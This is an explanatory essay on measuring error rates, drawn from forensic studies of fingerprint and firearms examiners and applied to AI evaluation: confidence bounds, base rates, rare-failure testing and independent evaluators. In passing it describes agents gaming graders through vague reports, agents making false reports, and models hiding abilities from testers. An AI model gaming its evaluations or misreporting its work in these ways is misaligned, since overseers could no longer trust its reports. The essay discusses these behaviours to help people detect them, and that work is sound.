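Unlike a bullet, an agent can also affect these figures. An agent that writes vague reports will probably get more undecided verdicts. If those count as passes, vagueness will improve its score, and developers who train agents on that score may end up teaching them to be vague.

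### The counts to publish

The working group asks anyone who cites a rate from its study to say whether the denominator includes all items, only the items that examiners considered usable, or only definite answers. That is a minimum. Readers who have the counts can calculate the rate that suits their own purpose, but they cannot work back from a percentage to the counts. For an AI evaluation, a full record would contain:

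- the number of cases that the testers planned, started and finished
- for each known answer, the number of cases with each verdict, including "undecided"
- the number of refusals, timeouts and crashes, listed separately for each type of task, with the cause of each crash
- the number of repeated runs, the reason for each, and both the first and the final result
- the number of cases that the testers dropped, and why
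- the number of graders who were invited, who agreed and who finished, with each one's errors and undecided verdicts
- the numerator and denominator of every percentage in the report

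## Calculating the error rate and what a result is worth

A reader who has the full counts can calculate how far a measured error rate may be from the true rate and how much a single result should change their beliefs.

The false positive rate (false positives divided by all cases without the property) and the sensitivity (true positives divided by all cases with it) are both estimates, because another set of examiners and samples would have given somewhat different counts. PCAST therefore wanted juries to hear an upper 95 percent confidence bound, the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data. If examiners make x errors in n independent cases, the bound is the rate u for which

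chance of x or fewer errors in n cases, if the true rate is u = 5%

If there were no errors, this is easy to solve. The chance of getting n cases right in a row is (1 − u)ⁿ, so

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Suppose examiners make no errors in 100 cases. If their true error rate were 3%, they would still have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of getting every case right, so the result doesn't rule out a rate that high. If they had made no errors in only ten cases, we couldn't rule out a rate of 26%.

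| Cases without an error | Upper 95% bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Beyond about 30 cases, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. If there were errors, the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, x+1, n−x) gives the bound, where x is the number of errors and n is the number of cases. In the transcript example, the grader wrongly flagged 12 of the 800 truthful reports on which it reached a decision, so the estimated error rate is 1.5% and the bound is about 2.4%.

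PCAST proposed telling juries that the error rate "could be as high as" the bound. Hendricks and Neumann (2019), in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies in forensic science*, object that this wording leaves out how probable such a high rate is. They are right, and PCAST's own appendix confuses the matter by describing a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds the bound. The 5% is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were at the bound. Calculating the probability of the rate itself also requires deciding which rates were plausible before the study. The bound still shows which rates a study has failed to rule out.

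### The FBI's fingerprint study

The FBI's study, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. To make the 224 non-matching pairs difficult, the researchers searched the prints of more than 58 million people for ones that resembled the crime-scene prints. Examiners saw the crime-scene print first and had to judge whether it was usable before the software showed them the other print.

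Examiners saw a non-matching pair 5,543 times:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Crime-scene print judged unusable | 558 |
| Crime-scene print judged good enough only for an exclusion | 902 |
| Inconclusive | 455 |
| Correct exclusion | 3,622 |
| False identification | 6 |

PCAST divided the six false identifications by the 3,628 definite answers in the last two rows. This gives a rate of 0.17%, or 1 in 604, with an upper bound of 0.33%, or 1 in 306.

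Five examiners made the six errors, which involved five crime-scene prints. Four of those five prints came from galvanized metal, and the chemical treatment often made their ridges look light instead of dark. Only 18% of the crime-scene prints in the non-matching pairs were of this kind. A laboratory that handles many such prints might have a higher error rate than the study's average, but five prints are too few to be sure.

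False exclusions were much more common, at 450 in 5,969 comparisons. Examiners learn little from casework about their own mistakes. In the test, 85% of examiners wrongly excluded at least one matching print, but 65% of those surveyed said they were unaware of having done so since their training.

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports that examiners repeated none of their errors when they were retested, about seven months later, on four of the pairs they had falsely identified. This is encouraging, but by the formula for flawless runs, the true repetition rate could still be as high as 53%.

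### The Miami-Dade study and its suspected clerical errors

The second study, *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014), came from the Miami-Dade police and tested 109 examiners with 80 crime-scene prints and the known prints of ten people. The examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 definite answers, a rate of 4.2% with an upper bound of 5.4%, or 1 in 18. In its appendix, PCAST says that a reliable method should certainly have a false positive rate below 5%. The estimated rate meets this standard, but the upper bound is too high to rule out a rate above 5%.

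The rate is about 25 times the FBI's, far too large a gap to be due to chance. The gap is also surprising because the Miami-Dade researchers did not search a large database for similar prints. Part of the explanation may be that the two studies counted different things. FBI participants compared a crime-scene print with one finger, while Miami-Dade participants compared it with the finger and palm prints of three people, so each decision offered many more chances of a false match. A confidence bound accounts only for chance variation within one study, not for such differences between studies, so PCAST was right to want jurors to hear both results.

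Without the 35 suspected clerical errors, the bound falls from 1 in 18 to 1 in 73. The statistics support PCAST's rule against removing errors after seeing the results, because the formula assumes that what counts as an error does not depend on how the test came out. If researchers can discard errors that look like slips, they can make the bound much lower without any improvement in the examiners. PCAST notes that the US drug regulator requires researchers to specify their analysis before a clinical trial for the same reason.

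The study's own retest is another reason to doubt that all 35 errors were slips. When participants saw some of their false identifications again, they repeated about 31% of them. Someone who had merely written down the wrong answer would seldom do so twice. If all 35 were one-off slips and the retested errors were typical, participants could have repeated at most the other 7 of the 42 errors, or 17%. The retest covered too few errors to be conclusive, but some of the supposed slips may have been real misjudgments.

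Pacheco and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 0.0% after a second examiner's check. According to PCAST, second examiners checked only 15 of the false identifications. They repeated none of these errors, but with so few checks, that result is compatible with a true repeat rate as high as 18%.

### When errors come in clusters

The formula for the bound treats every answer as if a new examiner had judged a new pair. But in the Ames firearms study, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false positives. PCAST noted that the rate seemed to vary greatly between examiners, but calculated a bound of 2.2% as though the 22 errors were unrelated.

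Counting error-prone examiners instead of errors shows why this matters. Five in 218 is 2.3%, but the same formula gives an upper bound of 4.8%, or about ten examiners in a group of that size. If each made four errors, the average for these five, they alone would make about 40 errors, and the false positive rate would be nearly 3%, which is above the bound PCAST reported. Giving the same 218 examiners more cartridge cases would measure more precisely how often those five make errors, but would add little information about how common such examiners are.

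Errors can also cluster by item, as they did on the galvanized metal in the FBI study. Hendricks and Neumann criticize PCAST for treating the results of black-box studies as independent when researchers use the same examiners and prints repeatedly. Different examiners' answers can also be correlated because of shared training. Ulery and colleagues had acknowledged the problem in their 2011 study and expected their confidence intervals to be somewhat too narrow.

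To account for this clustering, researchers can adapt the model that Luby and Kadane used for inconclusive answers, which has one term for the examiner and one for the item:

log-odds of an error = overall level + examiner effect + item effect

The log-odds is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of an error. Modeling the log-odds keeps the predicted chance between 0 and 1. The model treats the examiners as a sample from a wider population and estimates how much that population varies, then does the same for the items. Four errors by one person then count largely as evidence about that person, and the average becomes more uncertain.

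Such a model needs enough errors to estimate both how examiners differ and how prints differ. The FBI study's six false positives are hardly enough, so the answer will depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Hendricks and Neumann analyzed the same data differently. They simulated the whole experiment with various possible error rates and kept the rates whose simulated results resembled the real ones. Their estimates broadly agreed with the original ones, but their intervals were much wider.

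### Repeated runs and related tasks in AI tests

AI testers face the same problem when they run one task many times or write many versions of it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, addresses this problem. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, evaluators often give a single accuracy figure without saying whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

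If every task has the same number of runs, the uncertainty in generalised accuracy comes from two sources:

variance of the average = between-task variance / tasks + within-task variance / (tasks × runs per task)

Between-task variance is how much the model's chance of success differs from one task to another, and within-task variance is how much its results differ across repeated attempts at the same task. The between-task term disappears for benchmark accuracy because the tasks are fixed.

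Suppose an agent attempts 20 chores ten times each and succeeds in half of the 200 runs. The standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, depends on where the successes fall:

| Pattern of success | Standard error for these 20 chores | Standard error for similar chores in general |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on ten chores, always fails on ten | 0 points | 11 points |
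| Has a 50% chance in every run | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |

A tester who treated the runs as 200 separate tasks would report 3.5 points in both cases. In the top row, this would greatly overstate what the test shows about other chores, because the repeated runs add no information about them.

Keller and colleagues illustrate their methods with 22 language models on three public benchmarks. They found a real example of this contrast in two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. A group of models averaged about 83% on each set. The models answered each table question more consistently across runs, but their success varied more from one table question to the next. Repeated runs would therefore be less useful for the table questions, and testers would learn more by adding new ones.

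NIST also points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A company that claims its model is better at science needs to compare generalised accuracy. Keller and colleagues favour statistical models with question effects, which often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods. They gain this precision by making more assumptions, which testers can only partly check.

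Even generalised accuracy applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. If the benchmark is a poor sample of real use, no uncertainty calculation will correct for that.

By inference from the forensic reviews, the most serious mistake in safety tests is to count repeated runs as separate evidence that a failure is rare. If an agent makes no false reports in 200 independent chores, the upper bound on its rate of false reports is 1.5%. If the 200 runs are instead 20 chores repeated ten times, and each chore either always or never leads the agent to lie, the test has covered only 20 independent cases and the bound is 14%. A statistical model with task effects cannot correct for this, because a test without failures contains no information about how failures vary between tasks. Testers who can do 200 runs and want to rule out common failures should usually use 200 different chores.

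### From an error rate to the meaning of a flag

Whether most of a grader's flags are correct depends partly on the base rate, which is how common false reports are among those it reads. If false reports are rare, most flags can be wrong even when the false positive rate is low.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a flag as evidence:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / false positive rate

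In the transcript example, the grader flagged 75% of all false reports and 1.2% of all truthful ones, so the ratio is 62.5. A flag is 62.5 times as likely with a false report as with a truthful one. To find out what to believe after a flag, multiply the odds before it by this ratio:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

If one report in 100 is false, a flag raises the odds that a report is false from 1 to 99 to 62.5 to 99, a probability of about 39%. Among 10,000 reports, 100 are false, and the grader flags 75 of them. It also flags about 119 of the 9,900 truthful reports, so only 75 of about 194 flags are correct.

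In the test, 150 of 162 flags (93%) were correct, partly because the testers had included one false report for every five truthful ones. With the same error rates, about 87% of flags would be correct if one report in ten were false, but only about 6% would be if one in 1,000 were false.

Each verdict has its own likelihood ratio, including "undecided":

| Verdict | Share of false reports | Share of truthful reports | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the report is false, if 1 in 100 are |
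|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75% | 1.2% | 62.5 | 39% |
| Undecided | 15% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.75% |
| Cleared | 10% | 78.8% | 0.13 | 0.13% |

A report that this grader marks "undecided" is slightly less likely to be false than a report nobody has checked, so a company would be wrong to treat every "undecided" report as suspicious.

How often fingerprint identifications are correct also depends on the base rate. Ulery and colleagues found that 99.8% of the identifications in their 2011 test were correct, but 59% of the comparisons that could have led to an identification were true matches. If only one in 100 had been a true match, with the same error rates, about 81% of identifications would have been correct. Ulery and colleagues note that true matches are much more common when police already have a suspect for other reasons than when a database search supplies the candidates.

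Testers usually don't know the base rate, which may be the very thing they want to measure. They can estimate it from the share of reports that the grader flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If the grader flags 194 of 10,000 reports, or 1.94%, the estimated rate of false reports is 1%. But the grader's 1.2% false positive rate was estimated from only 12 errors in 1,000 truthful reports, and its upper bound is about 1.9%. At that rate, the grader would flag about as many reports even if all of them were truthful, so the testers could not rule out that the agent never makes false reports. They would need to measure the false positive rate more precisely with more truthful transcripts, or have someone check the 194 flagged reports against the files.

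### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The same uncertainty affects experiments that compare people with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading mid-2025 AI models without the safety filters that block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

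The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference, meaning that chance could easily have produced a gap of this size. The trial does not show that AI gives novices no help with dangerous biology.

People with AI completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as people without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, and also with AI raising it more than two and a half times, from 6.6% to about 17%. They are not compatible with a tenfold increase, which is useful to know because an increase that large would have been alarming.

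So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. By my rough calculation, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about 30% of the time if AI had doubled the completion rate.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. I think AI is more likely to have helped modestly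 than not at all, but the trial is also compatible with no effect.

A developer who wants to claim that a model gives novices no meaningful help should therefore say in advance how much help would be meaningful. (This advice is an inference.) This trial would support the claim, for the models and tasks it covered, if the limit were a fivefold increase, but not if it were a doubling, because 2.62 is more than 2. With so few people finishing, a trial would need roughly 500 people in each group to have a good chance of ruling out a doubling when AI makes no difference. Even a large trial of models from mid-2025 could not establish what their more capable successors can do.

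### How many tests a claim about rare failures needs

For rare and severe failures, the sample sizes are much larger still. The table shows roughly how many independent tests are necessary to bring the upper 95% bound down to a given rate:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
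| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

These numbers hold only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 75%, testers need a third more tests, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 4,000 clean results instead of 3,000.

Testers should choose the number of tests in advance and allow for some bad luck. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 fails half as often as a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, but it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. If the testers then keep testing until the upper bound on the failure rate falls below the limit, the chance that the bound is too low is no longer the stated 5%.

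The more people use a model, the rarer its failures must be. Suppose customers give an agent a million tasks a year, and the company wants the chance of any catastrophe that year to be below 10%. The failure rate must then be below about 1 in 9.5 million, and showing this directly would take about 28 million tests that resemble real use, with no failures.

Kaur calculates the failure rate below which this approach stops being practical. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, and they ask only that a clean result halve the odds of a given failure rate relative to a rate half as large, they can test for rates down to about 1 in 70,000. For rarer failures, Kaur argues, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

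One alternative is a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. Kaur describes a hypothetical red-team campaign that draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One clean result from this campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would when the failure rates being compared are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. But testers must first establish that the campaign works this well, which requires models known to be unsafe. Even if it succeeds against all ten of the unsafe models they have, it could still miss up to 26% of similar models.

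Testers can also divide a catastrophe into steps. Suppose a model complies with a certain type of dangerous request once in 1,000 times, and a separate filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. Testers could check each rate with a few thousand tests. Multiplying the rates gives one in a million, but as with two examiners' error rates, this is correct only if the failures are independent, so testers need to measure the filter on answers the model gave when it wrongly complied. If the filter misses one in ten of those, harmful answers get through once in 10,000 requests.

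## Having the test repeated by people with no stake in it

A confidence bound on a study's results accounts for chance, but not for easy samples, a lenient grader or a mistake in the data, and the people who ran the study may not want to look for such faults. Three of PCAST's six criteria guard against this by requiring researchers with no stake in the outcome, open data and repetition by separate groups. In 2016, firearms analysis failed the repetition criterion. PCAST concluded only that a single well-designed study, by the Ames Laboratory, could not establish that firearms examiners were accurate, not that they were inaccurate.

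### Why two studies can suffice when one does not

PCAST reasoned that scientific conclusions should be reproducible, and its 2017 addendum required at least two properly designed studies. Practitioners complained that PCAST never justified this number, and they had a point, since there is no sharp threshold at two. But a second study provides the first chance to check whether a result depended on who did the work.

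Suppose one study in five has a hidden fault that makes a method look more accurate than it is. If two groups work separately and their faults are unrelated, the chance that both studies are faulty is one in 25. If the second group copies the first group's design and recruits the same kind of volunteers, that chance could remain close to one in five. A study twice as large by the original team would tighten the confidence bound but keep any hidden fault.

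The fingerprint studies show how much a second group can add. With only the FBI's study, a jury would have heard that the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306. The Miami-Dade study raised that upper bound to 1 in 18. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) counts two studies as replicating if their results are consistent, given the uncertainty in the system they examine. By that definition, the fingerprint studies did not replicate each other's error rate, and they agreed only that examiners rarely match prints from different fingers.

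PCAST seems to have applied its criteria to fingerprints rather generously. It asked for separate groups "reaching similar conclusions", but accepted two studies whose error rates differed by a factor of 25. It also asked for researchers with no stake in the result, but the two studies came from the FBI and the Miami-Dade police, which both employ fingerprint examiners. A Department of Energy laboratory carried out the single firearms study, though a military forensic center commissioned it, so that study was arguably more independent than either fingerprint study. Firearms examiners could reasonably call this inconsistent, but it is a better reason to be cautious about fingerprints than to be lenient about firearms.

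### A second firearms study, with its data withheld

Researchers can take money from someone with a stake in the result and still have no stake themselves. PCAST pointed to drug trials, where a company starts and pays for the study but independent researchers, often academic physicians, carry it out.

The FBI's follow-up to the Ames study, which ran from 2016 to 2020, found a false positive rate of 0.9% for cartridge cases, close to the 1.0% in the original study when inconclusive answers are included in both denominators. But the follow-up only partly resembled the repetition that PCAST had wanted, because the Ames Laboratory conducted both studies and the FBI, which designed and funded the follow-up, had an interest in the answer. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* states that the FBI Laboratory began its research on pattern evidence in 2006 "to strengthen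 the admissibility" of examiners' decisions.

*A call for open science in forensics* describes what happened to the results. A 127-page technical report appeared online in October 2020, and federal prosecutors submitted it in a criminal case the following June. The report disappeared from the internet soon afterwards, and an FBI lawyer told examiners they could discuss a conference abstract that summarised only the accuracy results, but not the report itself. For three years, those who held the full data opposed releasing them, while prosecutors used the summary figures in court. The Ames researchers declined to be named as authors of the journal articles, whose remaining authors all worked for the FBI.

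The researchers had said that their non-matching pairs were challenging, but reviewers later found that many of the pairs differed in class characteristics and so were very easy to exclude. The researchers eventually acknowledged that the study might have included such pairs. Finding this out required the data, because the published rate of 0.9% doesn't show how difficult the pairs were.

Critics can have a stake too. Nicholas Scurich, who wrote *A call for open science in forensics* with Thomas Albright, testifies in court on forensic evidence. Open data allow readers to check the FBI's claims and Scurich's without trusting either. Scurich and Albright propose that researchers publicly register "forensic trials" and release the data, as in trials of new drugs.

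Academic researchers can also make mistakes, and part of the value of having a second group repeat a test is that a third can check its work. In May 2023, Guyll, Madon and colleagues, a separate group of university psychologists, reported uniformly low error rates in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, though other measures of performance varied with the model of gun. Four months later, Rosenblum, Chin and colleagues objected in *Commentary on Guyll et al. (2023)* that the study had misused a statistical method and made highly inflated claims as a result.

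### What prosecutors and practitioners objected to

The National District Attorneys Association attacked PCAST's report before its official release. It said that investigators and lawyers used the methods reliably every day, that judges and cross-examination kept out bad evidence, and that PCAST was usurping the role of the courts. *The National District Attorneys Association's Slam* (2016), a commentary on the association's press release, replies that coin flips also produce correct answers every day, and that cross-examining a phrenologist would not make phrenology a science. As for the courts' role, PCAST had left decisions about admitting evidence to them.

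Firearms practitioners made a more detailed case in OSAC's *Response to the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2016). OSAC is a national organisation that develops forensic standards, and 16 of the 20 members of its firearms subcommittee were practitioners. They objected that PCAST had discounted eight of the nine studies it examined because of their design. In several of these, examiners had made few mistakes even with guns manufactured one after another. OSAC argued that such studies together strongly support the method.

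Adding up studies can mislead. OSAC cited two studies in which examiners compared 1,037 pairs from different guns without a false match. But in the larger study, which supplied 704 of the pairs, examiners called 97% of them inconclusive and, according to PCAST, gave only 18 definite answers. Even if those answers were independent, 18 correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 15%. The other study did not report how many definite answers its examiners gave.

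The Department of Justice issued a longer rebuttal on January 13, 2021, a week before the administration left office. It denied that there is only one way to validate a method, and held that validity should be judged on the relevant literature as a whole. It also argued that no error rate from an experiment applies to every laboratory, examiner and case, especially as experiments leave out safeguards such as a second examiner's check. In its view, the risk that matters in a trial is the risk of error in that case, and the best protection is to have the evidence tested again.

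The department was right that error rates from experiments do not automatically apply to casework, and the specialists who reviewed the NIST and Noblis bullet study later gave similar advice. But the department's statement also offered a false positive rate of "around 1% or less" as a good measure of the method's potential error. If experimental rates are too weak a guide to casework to be used against examiners, they are also too weak to be used in their favour. Retesting gives less protection than one might expect, because the court-appointed expert in the Mayfield case retested the fingerprint and repeated the FBI's mistake.

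The Union of Concerned Scientists (2021) petitioned the department that June to retract the statement. Democracy Forward's *Union of Concerned Scientists Calls on DOJ to Retract Trump Anti-Science Statement* complains that nobody had signed the statement. That makes it hard to know whether scientists had reviewed it, though it would be a poor reason to reject a sound argument.

In *The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) Report*, Melson (2018), of George Washington University's law school, applied PCAST's standards to its own report. Melson objected that nobody had peer-reviewed it, and that PCAST had not shown general acceptance for its view that only black-box studies can validate a subjective method. These are reasonable complaints about a report that asked others for outside review. But PCAST's central demand, that accuracy be measured on cases with known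 answers, does not depend on its authority, since US regulators expect the same of companies that make medical tests.

### PCAST's reply

PCAST invited its critics to send studies it had missed. It received 26 written responses and considered the more than 400 papers they cited, most of which it had already reviewed. Many forensic organisations argued that a subjective method could be validated without such testing. PCAST answered that none of them had identified another way to validate one.

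The responses from individual disciplines supported this. OSAC's materials subcommittee acknowledged that nobody knew the error rate of microscopic hair comparison, which was the whole issue for PCAST, but said that this did not make the discipline any less scientific. A leading footwear researcher, Lesley Hammer, confirmed that nobody had published a test of whether examiners could match a print to a particular shoe by its accidental marks. The first such test was under way at West Virginia University.

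OSAC's fingerprint subcommittee compared examiners to doctors, who often treat patients based on experience. PCAST replied that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, whereas the law requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods.

The same subcommittee worried that many black-box studies would use up money needed to make the methods objective, and PCAST partly agreed. It said that once a subjective method has been properly tested, developing an objective replacement is probably a better investment than more black-box studies. A discipline without such evidence can either test its examiners or have them stop testifying until it has an objective method.

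### Can many flawed studies add up to a sound one?

By 2024 researchers had tested firearms examiners many times. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, found 28 such studies and judged all of them incapable of establishing the field's validity. They are statisticians, and they used the standards for medical tests in which a person interprets an image, such as a mammogram. They looked for five flaws:

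- **Sample size:** Nobody calculated in advance how many guns, examiners and comparisons the study needed.
- **Representativeness:** Nobody showed that the guns, ammunition and examiners resembled those in real cases.
- **Inconclusive answers:** Researchers ignored them or in effect counted them as correct.
- **Confidence intervals:** Researchers gave none, or ignored the fact that the same examiners and guns appeared repeatedly.
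- **Missing data:** Researchers did not use suitable methods to deal with unanswered items and absent participants.

Every study had every flaw, with a few exceptions such as small studies with no missing data. Cuellar and colleagues consider any one of the last four flaws enough to make a study unsound. They conclude that the error rates of firearms examiners remain unknown, and that pooling the studies cannot help because the studies share the same flaws.

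Suppose ten studies each find 10 false matches in 1,000 independent comparisons, a rate of 1%. The upper confidence bound is 1.7% for each study and 1.2% for all ten pooled. Suppose also that all ten relied on volunteers, who are more careful than their colleagues, and that the rate for the whole profession is 1.5%. That rate is below each study's bound but above the pooled bound, so a reader of the pooled result would wrongly rule it out.

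Chin, Growns and colleagues (2026), in *Towards cumulative forensic science*, respond that a study with any one of these flaws can still contribute to a strong body of evidence. But they say the research as a whole must avoid the flaws, and they agree that firearms research appears not to have done so. The disagreement is mostly about what to do with a flawed study. If one study has representative guns but too few examiners, and another has many examiners but only one model of gun, each can partly make up for the other's weakness. Ten studies that all rely on volunteers can't do this, because they share the same weakness.

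Flawed studies can also be informative when we know which way the flaw biases the results. Several bite-mark studies used closed sets, which tend to make examiners look better, yet false positive rates were typically above 10%. A fairer test would probably have produced worse results, so these studies are good evidence against bite-mark matching. Firearms studies that gave examiners similar help and found almost no errors are much weaker evidence for firearms matching.

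In *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024) reanalysed examiners' answers from existing studies to estimate how strongly each comparison supported a common source. Some likelihood ratios were below 10, whereas the terms examiners use may imply 10,000 or more. If the studies overstated examiners' accuracy, the true gap could be larger.

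Cuellar and colleagues have the better argument on whether anyone can tell a jury the error rate of firearms examiners in general. But their conclusion that statements about a common source "do not have a scientific basis" goes further than the studies' flaws justify. Examiners in open tests called a match far more often when the gun was the right one, and neither missing data nor poor confidence intervals could plausibly explain all of that difference. The studies show that examiners have skill, but not how often they make errors in casework.

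Anyone who combines studies must also let others check how they did it. *The transparency and reproducibility of systematic reviews in forensic science* examined 100 reviews published between 2018 and 2021. Only 7% reported being registered. Of the 23 that combined results statistically, one stated that its data were available and none stated that its code was.

### A reviewer without the power to regulate

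PCAST proposed that NIST, the federal measurement institute, publish an annual report on which methods studies had validated, so that courts would not have to assess this literature alone. Physics Today reported that PCAST intended these evaluations to inform courts, the Justice Department and forensic scientists, without giving NIST a formal regulatory role. PCAST also wanted NIST to lead efforts to make fingerprint, firearms and complex DNA analysis objective. According to PCAST, NIST had an approach ready by January 2017 but needed funding to carry it out.

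NIST has since reviewed the scientific foundations of individual methods. The criteria it set out in 2020, which Cuellar and colleagues quote, include whether test results can be expected to reflect performance in casework. Its review of DNA mixtures followed in 2024. NIST also took part in the 2024 bullet study.

In the DNA review, NIST's scientists could say publicly that laboratories had not released enough detail for an outsider to judge their reliability, which a laboratory might hesitate to say about itself. A reviewer without regulatory power also has no past approvals of methods to defend, but it can only ask for the missing data.

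### When the method is a company's secret

Outsiders cannot repeat a test if they cannot use the method. This is a particular problem with software that companies sell to forensic laboratories. The DNA program STRmix had been used in more than 220,000 cases worldwide by 2020, according to its creator. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) that defence lawyers in the United States often cannot examine such programs properly.

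Many people have called for defendants to see the source code. Reading it can uncover programming mistakes, but Abebe and colleagues point out that, without running the program, it may reveal little about whether the statistics are sound. The program could carry out every instruction correctly and still rest on a false assumption about how DNA degrades.

They propose that the defence choose test samples that resemble the case, and what to measure. If the suspect's brother might have touched the door handle, for example, the defence could run the program on many mixtures that contain a brother's DNA and count how often it wrongly implicates the suspect. A developer's average over unrelated people would not measure this. The defence needs a working copy of the program, permission to run it many times, and the laboratory's settings. The source code is also useful because it can help explain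 a strange result.

This suggests that outside testers of an AI model need much the same things. Reading the numbers that make up a trained model reveals even less about how it behaves than reading code reveals about an ordinary program, so testers need to run the exact version the company will release, with its instructions, tools and filters, on tasks the company has not seen. Access to the model's internal workings or to a version without filters may help them find out why it failed, or whether it is hiding an ability.

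### Outside evaluators of AI companies

When an AI company tests its own model, it chooses the tasks, the grader, the threshold and which results to publish. Its tests are still worth having, because it knows the model best and has the fullest access to it. As with the bite-mark studies, their value depends on whether the result favors the tester. A company has little reason to invent a failure, so a bad result is more credible than an equally well-documented good one.

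Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that outsiders have had little of this control. Companies decide whether to invite or hire them, sometimes withhold details of the model, and may give them very little time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed outside evaluators with privileges like those of employees.

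Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice. According to Kalkar and colleagues, tensions over publishing the findings already threaten the independence of these evaluations, and limits on information and time raise doubts about the methods and the strength of the results.

Embedded evaluators could still learn much more than outsiders usually do, but their work can fall short of PCAST's criteria. (PCAST wrote nothing about AI companies, so this is an inference.) If a company gives only one group enough access to test a property of its models thoroughly, the result is like firearms analysis in 2016, which had one good study that nobody had repeated. A company could admit several groups and still have this problem if it gave each a different property to test.

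The terms of publication matter too. A company can have good reasons to remove a trade secret or instructions for an attack from a report. The evaluators could then state how much the company removed and whether the remaining text still supports their conclusion. A three-month delay in publication might be harmless for a fingerprint study, but an AI company may have replaced the model by then.

Kalkar and colleagues write that outside evaluation of AI currently depends on the goodwill of a few companies. They also worry that evaluators and company staff belong to the same social circles and think alike about risk. Evaluators who share a company's assumptions may miss the same problems the company does, much as two AI graders with similar training can make the same mistakes.

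### Who should choose and pay the evaluator

Payment causes trouble mainly when the company that pays also chooses the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk. The proposed alternative is an independent verification organization, a licensed body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements:

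| Question | Usual practice | Proposal by Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The company | The administrator of a common fund |
| Who pays? | The company directly, if it commissions the work | Companies, through compulsory fees to the fund |
| Who decides on access? | The company | The evaluator proposes, an oversight body reviews, and an arbitrator settles disputes |
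| Who sees the results? | Largely up to the company | The company and the oversight body see everything; the public sees a statement of scope, result and limits |

Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, evaluators would record their plan before testing and justify any later changes. They could also report that they lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company would gain nothing by withholding evidence. Kalkar and colleagues borrow some of these ideas from forensic science. They cite PCAST's report as a model for reviewing whether a method works, and they want evaluators to take proficiency tests, hidden in their routine work where possible.

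The fund would keep a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. This comes closest to what PCAST wanted. But the administrator would release the money in response to documented signs of risk or doubtful evidence, so a reassuring result might never be repeated. Fingerprint laboratories can miss errors in a similar way when they recheck identifications but not exclusions. The fund could address this by using part of the reserve to repeat a random sample of evaluations with favourable results.

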